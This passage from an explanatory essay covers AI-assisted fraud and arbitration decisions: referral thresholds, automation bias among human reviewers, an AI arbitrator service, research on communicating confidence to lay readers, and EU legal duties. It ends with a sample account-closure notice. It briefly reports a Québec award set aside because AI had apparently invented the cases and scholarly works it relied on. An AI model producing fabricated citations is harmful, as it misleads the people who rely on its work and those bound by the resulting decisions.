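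If reviewers can take only 200 of the 500 cases the payment platform wants to refer, it can more simply raise c, the cost it assigns to each review, until the queue fits. Any c between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves only the 200 people at 0.8 in the queue. Counting each review at its actual cost of 0.5, the total cost is then 405.

### A person signs every award

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for construction disputes needs no rule for referring cases to a person, because a person finalises all of them. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service covers two-party disputes in which both sides opt in and rely on documents alone. The parties first check that the AI has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. Law360 (2025) reports that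 the Association trained the system on about 1,400 of its past cases.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* web page advertises cost savings of 35–45% alongside "100% Human Judgment". These promises partly conflict. The AI can save money by sorting and summarising documents, but the saving shrinks as the arbitrator redoes more of the reasoning. The order of work also matters. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* describes the AI drafting an award before the arbitrator's review, so the arbitrator starts from an answer and looks for faults in it.

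Nobody knows yet how often arbitrators would change a draft. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The Law360 article predicts that challenges will focus partly on whether the human exercised independent judgment.

### When reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, could make referral worse than no review. Suppose the platform's reviewers see the words "suspected fraud" and close every account that reaches them. The 500 referred cases would then produce 160 false findings, and the total cost would rise from 465 without any review to 1,815. Even if reviewers close only some of the accounts at 0.8 without checking and judge the rest perfectly, the platform would do better to leave all of those accounts open once the unchecked share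 exceeds one in six. For the accounts at 0.6, the limit is one in 36.

A person's involvement doesn't guarantee a real check. Michigan's agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its computer had passed to an investigator, although the agency was also applying stricter rules by then. People who supervise AI agents also approve more automatically as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble is reasonable when code is easy to fix, but it is less suitable for a binding verdict.

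The clearest legal example is a Québec arbitration in which an association of care-home operators claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the association had missed a 90-day deadline, but the Superior Court set the award aside on April 22, 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the cases and scholarly works central to the arbitrator's reasoning did not exist, and that AI had apparently invented them. The court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. It said this arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*).

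The ruling does not forbid arbitrators from using AI. The award could have stood if the arbitrator had checked the sources, or if the false ones had been unimportant. Québec's courts have since restricted their own judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

The losing side could prove its point because invented citations are easy to check. Law360 asks how anyone would detect overreliance on AI without such an obvious error. An arbitrator who signs a fluent draft with real citations but a bad argument leaves no evidence that is as easy to check.

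### How to tell whether review is real

An operator who controls the whole process can find out more than a court can. It can use calibrated estimates to predict how often reviewers should clear people. Of the 200 people with a 0.8 probability of guilt, about 40 should be innocent. If reviewers clear only eight of the 200, either they condemned at least about 32 innocent people or the estimates are wrong, and a random audit can show which.

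The operator can also mix in old cases whose answers it knows, including some in which the AI's draft is wrong, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. For a sample of cases, reviewers should record their own view before they see the AI's. Comparing those views with their decisions after seeing a draft shows how much the draft sways them. Reviewers also need enough time to investigate, and they should not be penalized under any performance target for disagreeing.

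### Panels of models

A second opinion from other models costs much less than one from a person. Suppose a panel of models costs 0.05 per case and is wrong 10% of the time. If the platform sent the panel everyone with a probability of 0.6 or higher, its total cost would fall to 302, compared with 375 with perfect human reviewers.

That error rate is hard to achieve on these particular cases. If the first AI has already drawn everything useful from the file and puts the probability of fraud at 0.8, a panel that reads the same file can't be right much more than 80% of the time. A panel helps when the first AI has missed something or when the panel can gather new evidence. Its members also need to make different mistakes. With three models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they all fail on the same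 cases. Models' errors tend to overlap, so the majority's accuracy will usually fall between the two.

The panel can include weaker models. In Li's analysis, a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because software can reverse its votes. This again assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and the operator needs labelled cases to find out which judges' votes to reverse.

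The platform's most practical use of a panel may be to choose which cases people review. If several different models agree after separate checks, the combined estimate may move out of the referral range, and reviewers can focus on the accounts where the models disagree. An arbitrator has less freedom to use a panel this way, because under the Québec ruling the parties are entitled to the judgment of the person they chose, however many models agree.

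## Tell lay people how confident the decision is

Whether software or a person handles a case, the platform has to tell someone the result. It could write "fraud is 62% likely" or "fraud is likely", or give only the verdict. The best choice depends on what the reader has to do next.

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person bound by the verdict | Whether to reply, and later whether to appeal | The accusation and the evidence, then the finding, the standard of proof, any gaps in the evidence and the way to appeal | Before the verdict and again with it |
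| The person reviewing it | Whether the verdict is right | The AI's estimate, the evidence behind it and how often similar estimates have been right | After recording their own view |
| The user of an AI assistant | Whether to act on its advice | The chance of a mistake, its cost and whether they can undo the action | Before acting |

A user who asks an assistant whether an invoice is genuine needs a probability because they have to weigh the risk, whereas an account holder can do little with a probability except dispute it.

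### How people read "likely"

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers meant. For "likely", the answers averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so 60% and 86% were both ordinary readings. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%, which on the payment platform would be two different standards of proof.

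Official definitions of "likely" also differ. It means 55–80% in the American intelligence guidelines. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel.

Wintle and colleagues also tested ways of explaining the words. They asked each participant what numerical range a word meant and measured how much it overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside them. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked it. A platform that defines "likely" on a help page should therefore expect many customers never to see the definition. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely", which is a reason to avoid phrases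 such as "unlikely to be innocent".

### Standards of proof in words and numbers

Numbers also help people apply a standard of proof. In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors in civil cases three standards of proof, defined either in the usual legal language or as probabilities of 51%, 71% and 91%. If jurors understand the standards, plaintiffs should win less often as the standard gets stricter, and this happened only when the standards were defined as probabilities.

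Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same pattern. It also found that definitions combining numbers with legal wording worked, although the combination had failed in the 1985 experiments. This supports telling an account holder that the platform requires a probability above 90%, rather than "strong evidence". But jurors were applying a standard to someone else's case, and a person who has just lost an account may read the same number differently.

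### Forensic scales

Forensic scientists have a related problem when they tell a jury how strongly a fingerprint or DNA sample supports the prosecution. Many use a fixed scale that converts likelihood ratios into words. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give this example, based on European guidelines.

| Likelihood ratio | Wording |
|---|---|
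| 2 to 10 | Weak support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support |

These phrases describe the evidence but leave out the base rate. The platform's score of 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of about 18, so it would count as "moderate support" both among the 1,000 suspicious accounts and among all customers. The same score means a 95% chance of fraud among the suspicious accounts, but only about 15% among all customers.

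When an expert describes weak evidence of guilt only in words, people can mistake it for evidence of innocence. In an experiment by the psychologist Kristy Martire, described in NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 made mock jurors slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, as it should. When the expert called the same evidence "weak or limited" support for guilt, they became less confident. A later experiment gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial. According to Morrison and colleagues, 64% of those who saw only the words treated weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence, compared with 32% of those who also saw the whole scale and 13% of those who saw a number instead.

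Jurors may react this way because they assume, sometimes reasonably, that a prosecutor who offers weak evidence has nothing better. A platform that lists a minor point as "weak evidence of fraud" should expect some readers to count it in the customer's favour. It can avoid this by leaving out points that barely affected the result, or by saying that a point makes fraud slightly more likely.

People also underrate strong evidence. Researchers can measure this by asking people for the odds of guilt before and after they see the evidence, then dividing the second figure by the first. In the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 million often changed people's odds by a factor of less than ten. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000, that evidence should raise them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Someone who multiplies the odds by only ten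 ends up at 1 to 100, or about 1%.

Reasonable caution may explain part of this gap. Seven of the 17 papers in the review asked about guilt, although the likelihood ratio concerned only whether a trace came from the defendant. A juror can accept that a shoeprint is the defendant's and still doubt that the defendant committed the crime. Participants may also have doubted the expert. Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research doesn't show which format people understand best.

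The platform has an easier task than a forensic scientist, who reports the strength of the evidence and leaves the starting odds to the court. The platform knows the base rate among its own cases, so its software can multiply the starting odds by the strength of the evidence and give readers the result.

### A rare match does not make innocence rare

A notice that mentions a match can lead readers into the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Suppose a thief used a stolen card, and the thief is equally likely to be any of 1,000 customers. The platform knows what kind of phone the thief used, and only 1% of innocent customers have one like it. It finds a customer whose phone matches. About 10 innocent customers have such a phone, and so does the thief, so without other evidence this customer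 is probably innocent. A reader who commits the fallacy would put the chance of innocence at only 1%.

| | Phone matches | Phone doesn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent customers | 10 | 989 | 999 |
| All | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

About 11 people have a matching phone, and ten of them are innocent. Without other evidence, a customer with a matching phone is about 91% likely to be innocent.

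*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* notes that defenders, judges and journalists make this mistake as well as prosecutors. The biology paper *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* gives a more familiar example. About 2% of women in Massachusetts are pregnant at any given time, but it would be absurd to conclude that a pregnant person has a 2% chance of being a woman.

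Estimates of how often people make this mistake depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015) tested 541 people on DNA and shoeprint evidence. Morrison and colleagues report that 86% of those who saw a likelihood ratio accepted at least one statement containing the mistake, compared with 26% of those who saw only words such as "extremely strong". But the false statements resembled the numerical testimony, so some people may have accepted them without reading closely.

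The error was much less common in a 2025 experiment that asked people for their own odds before and after the evidence. Among those who had heard an explanation of likelihood ratios, 13% gave answers consistent with the error, compared with 17% of those who had not. This difference is too small to show that the explanation helped.

Counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies, make the reasoning easier to follow, but most people still fail Bayesian problems in this format, as the title of *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* indicates. The platform should therefore do the calculation itself and write "of every 11 customers with a matching phone, about 10 are innocent".

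### What users think a model knows

Most AI assistants give users an explanation without a numerical confidence level. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge whether an answer is right from the explanation alone. Across the experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

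The models' internal confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

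Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". To simulate a system whose wording matched its confidence, they kept only the judgments in which the phrase fitted the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but the answers they chose themselves did not. Most of them knew too little about the topics to find a better answer when the model was unsure.

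These models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt better, but an operator can't assume that a model uses words of doubt as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

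In another test, each model chose a word for a number and then, in a separate query, converted the word back into a number. The strongest models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance. So if one AI agent passes its estimate to another, it should send the number, not a word.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, propose working out what each word of doubt means when a particular model uses it. They collect the model's answers to questions in mathematics, science and medicine, note which of these words it used and check which answers were right. An algorithm then gives each word the value that best predicts correctness, keeping the values of rare words close to those of words with similar meanings. For an operator who already has a calibrated probability, it is simpler to have ordinary code insert the number than to let the model choose a word.

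### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

Telling people how confident an AI is doesn't reliably help them decide. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions each. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could check them online. One group wasn't shown the AI's uncertainty, and the others were shown it in three forms.

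| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in their own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. A single score made people less sure of themselves without changing how often they agreed with the AI. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, the opposite of the intended effect. Scores for each step made people less likely to open the sources, perhaps because the display made it look as if the steps had already been checked. The AI's uncertainty estimates came from a small, older model and were often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

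Other experiments suggest that stated confidence affects how sure people feel more than whether they are right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and about 5.6 when it was not, regardless of the type of explanation they received. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, but how much it mattered depended on the quality of the AI's explanation.

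*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that suggests one reason for these results. People accepted confident recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low confidence score helps only if the user can act on it, for example by phoning the company that sent the invoice. The paper also cites evidence that seeing how often an AI has been right influences people more than its stated confidence does. An assistant could therefore show its user, "About 3 in 100 invoices like this one turned out to be fake. You can't reverse this payment. You can check by calling the supplier."

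People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people clouds of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgment of which colour was more common and its confidence, and asked them whether the AI was right. The two colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence was informative. With an overconfident AI, people were correct 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people never really learned to use its confidence.

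A reviewer who handles hundreds of cases could learn the same way if the platform reported back after each audit. An account holder gets one verdict and no such feedback, so any number in the notice has to be right the first time.

### Should a verdict carry a percentage?

Suppose a seller has to refund a buyer because the AI estimates a 62% probability that the parcel never arrived, and the threshold is 50%. A notice that "the parcel did not arrive" conceals a 38% chance that the finding is false. Printing the percentage would be more honest.

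Knowing the confidence would also help people decide whether to appeal. With a threshold of 0.75, an account holder whose probability of guilt is 0.76 can reverse the verdict with evidence that is only about 1.06 times as probable if they are innocent as if they are guilty. Someone at 0.95 needs a ratio of more than 6.3. If the notice gave only the verdict, both would receive the same one, and the first might not appeal even though almost any relevant document would have been enough.

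But there are good reasons not to print the percentage. Another well-calibrated model might have given the same person a different figure. Fraudsters could open several accounts, vary their payments and watch how the score changes. The losing party may also refuse to accept a verdict stated with so much doubt. Most participants in Wells's bus experiment wouldn't find a company liable on an 80% probability from statistics, and someone who has just lost a case is unlikely to be easier to convince.

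A percentage can also harm people whom the platform clears. If the platform told the 300 account holders with a 0.6 probability of fraud that they had probably committed it but could keep their accounts, it would be accusing 120 innocent people. Scotland's "not proven" verdict attracted the same complaint. When the platform leaves an account open, it should tell the holder only that it has not found fraud.

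There is little direct evidence on whether a percentage makes a binding decision seem fairer. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing uncertainty made no significant difference to how people rated the AI system afterwards, but participants were answering quiz questions and had nothing to lose. Research on procedural fairness by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others has found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they could give their side and felt the decision-maker treated them with respect. A platform that wants people to accept its verdicts therefore has better reason to let them give their side first than to add or remove a percentage.

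A reasonable compromise is to print a plain verdict, the numerical threshold, and how often verdicts on similarly strong evidence are wrong. Pollanen proposes a similar plain-language warning for pretrial risk reports. The error rate should come from random audits and cover a broad band of cases, which makes it less useful to fraudsters than an exact score. The individual estimate should go to the reviewer, and to the account holder on appeal.

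The platform would have to tell the seller whose case was decided at 62% confidence that almost four in ten such decisions are wrong. If it is unwilling to print that, it should ask whether the case needs more evidence or a human reviewer before the decision becomes binding.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to disclose when it makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The company also has to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. If it relies on a contract or the person's consent to make the decision this way, it has to let them have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

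The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A platform that has already tested whether an account would have stayed open if its payments had looked honest has much of this explanation ready.

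The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone. The company using the system has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so this right may not cover the platform's account closures. The list also includes some AI used to resolve disputes outside court. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so operators need to check the current timetable.

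Neither law requires a company to print a probability. Both focus more on reasons, which a person also needs in order to appeal.

### A sample notice

The notice below is for an account holder whose own payments led the AI to estimate a 0.95 probability of fraud, on a platform with a threshold of 0.9. Before using such a notice, the platform should show it to ordinary people and ask them what the finding was, how often such findings are wrong, and what evidence could change the result. If many of them can't answer, the platform should rewrite the notice.

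> **We have closed your account**
>
> We closed your account on 3 March because we found that you used it to take payments from stolen cards.
>
> **The standard we applied.** We close an account for fraud only if the evidence makes fraud more than 90% likely. You do not have to prove that you are innocent. We regularly investigate a random sample of closed accounts. When the evidence was about as strong as in your case, about 5 in 100 account holders turned out to be innocent.
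>
> **The main evidence.** Between 10 and 14 February, you received 14 payments from cards that their owners had reported stolen. Someone using your usual phone moved the money to your bank account within an hour of each payment.
>
> **What we did not have.** You told us that you had sold phones to these customers. We asked for invoices or delivery records on 17 and 24 February but did not receive any. We have not spoken to the buyers.
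>
> **What could change the decision.** You can send us delivery records for these sales, or anything that suggests someone else was using your phone.
>
> **How we decided.** An AI system assessed the evidence and closed your account automatically. No person has reviewed the decision yet.
>
> **How to contest it.** You can appeal free of charge until 2 April by replying to this message or calling the number on our website. A person will look at your evidence, speak to you if you wish and decide whether to reopen your account. You can also ask for a copy of the evidence and the AI's estimate. We will not take any money from your balance while you can still appeal or we are considering your appeal.
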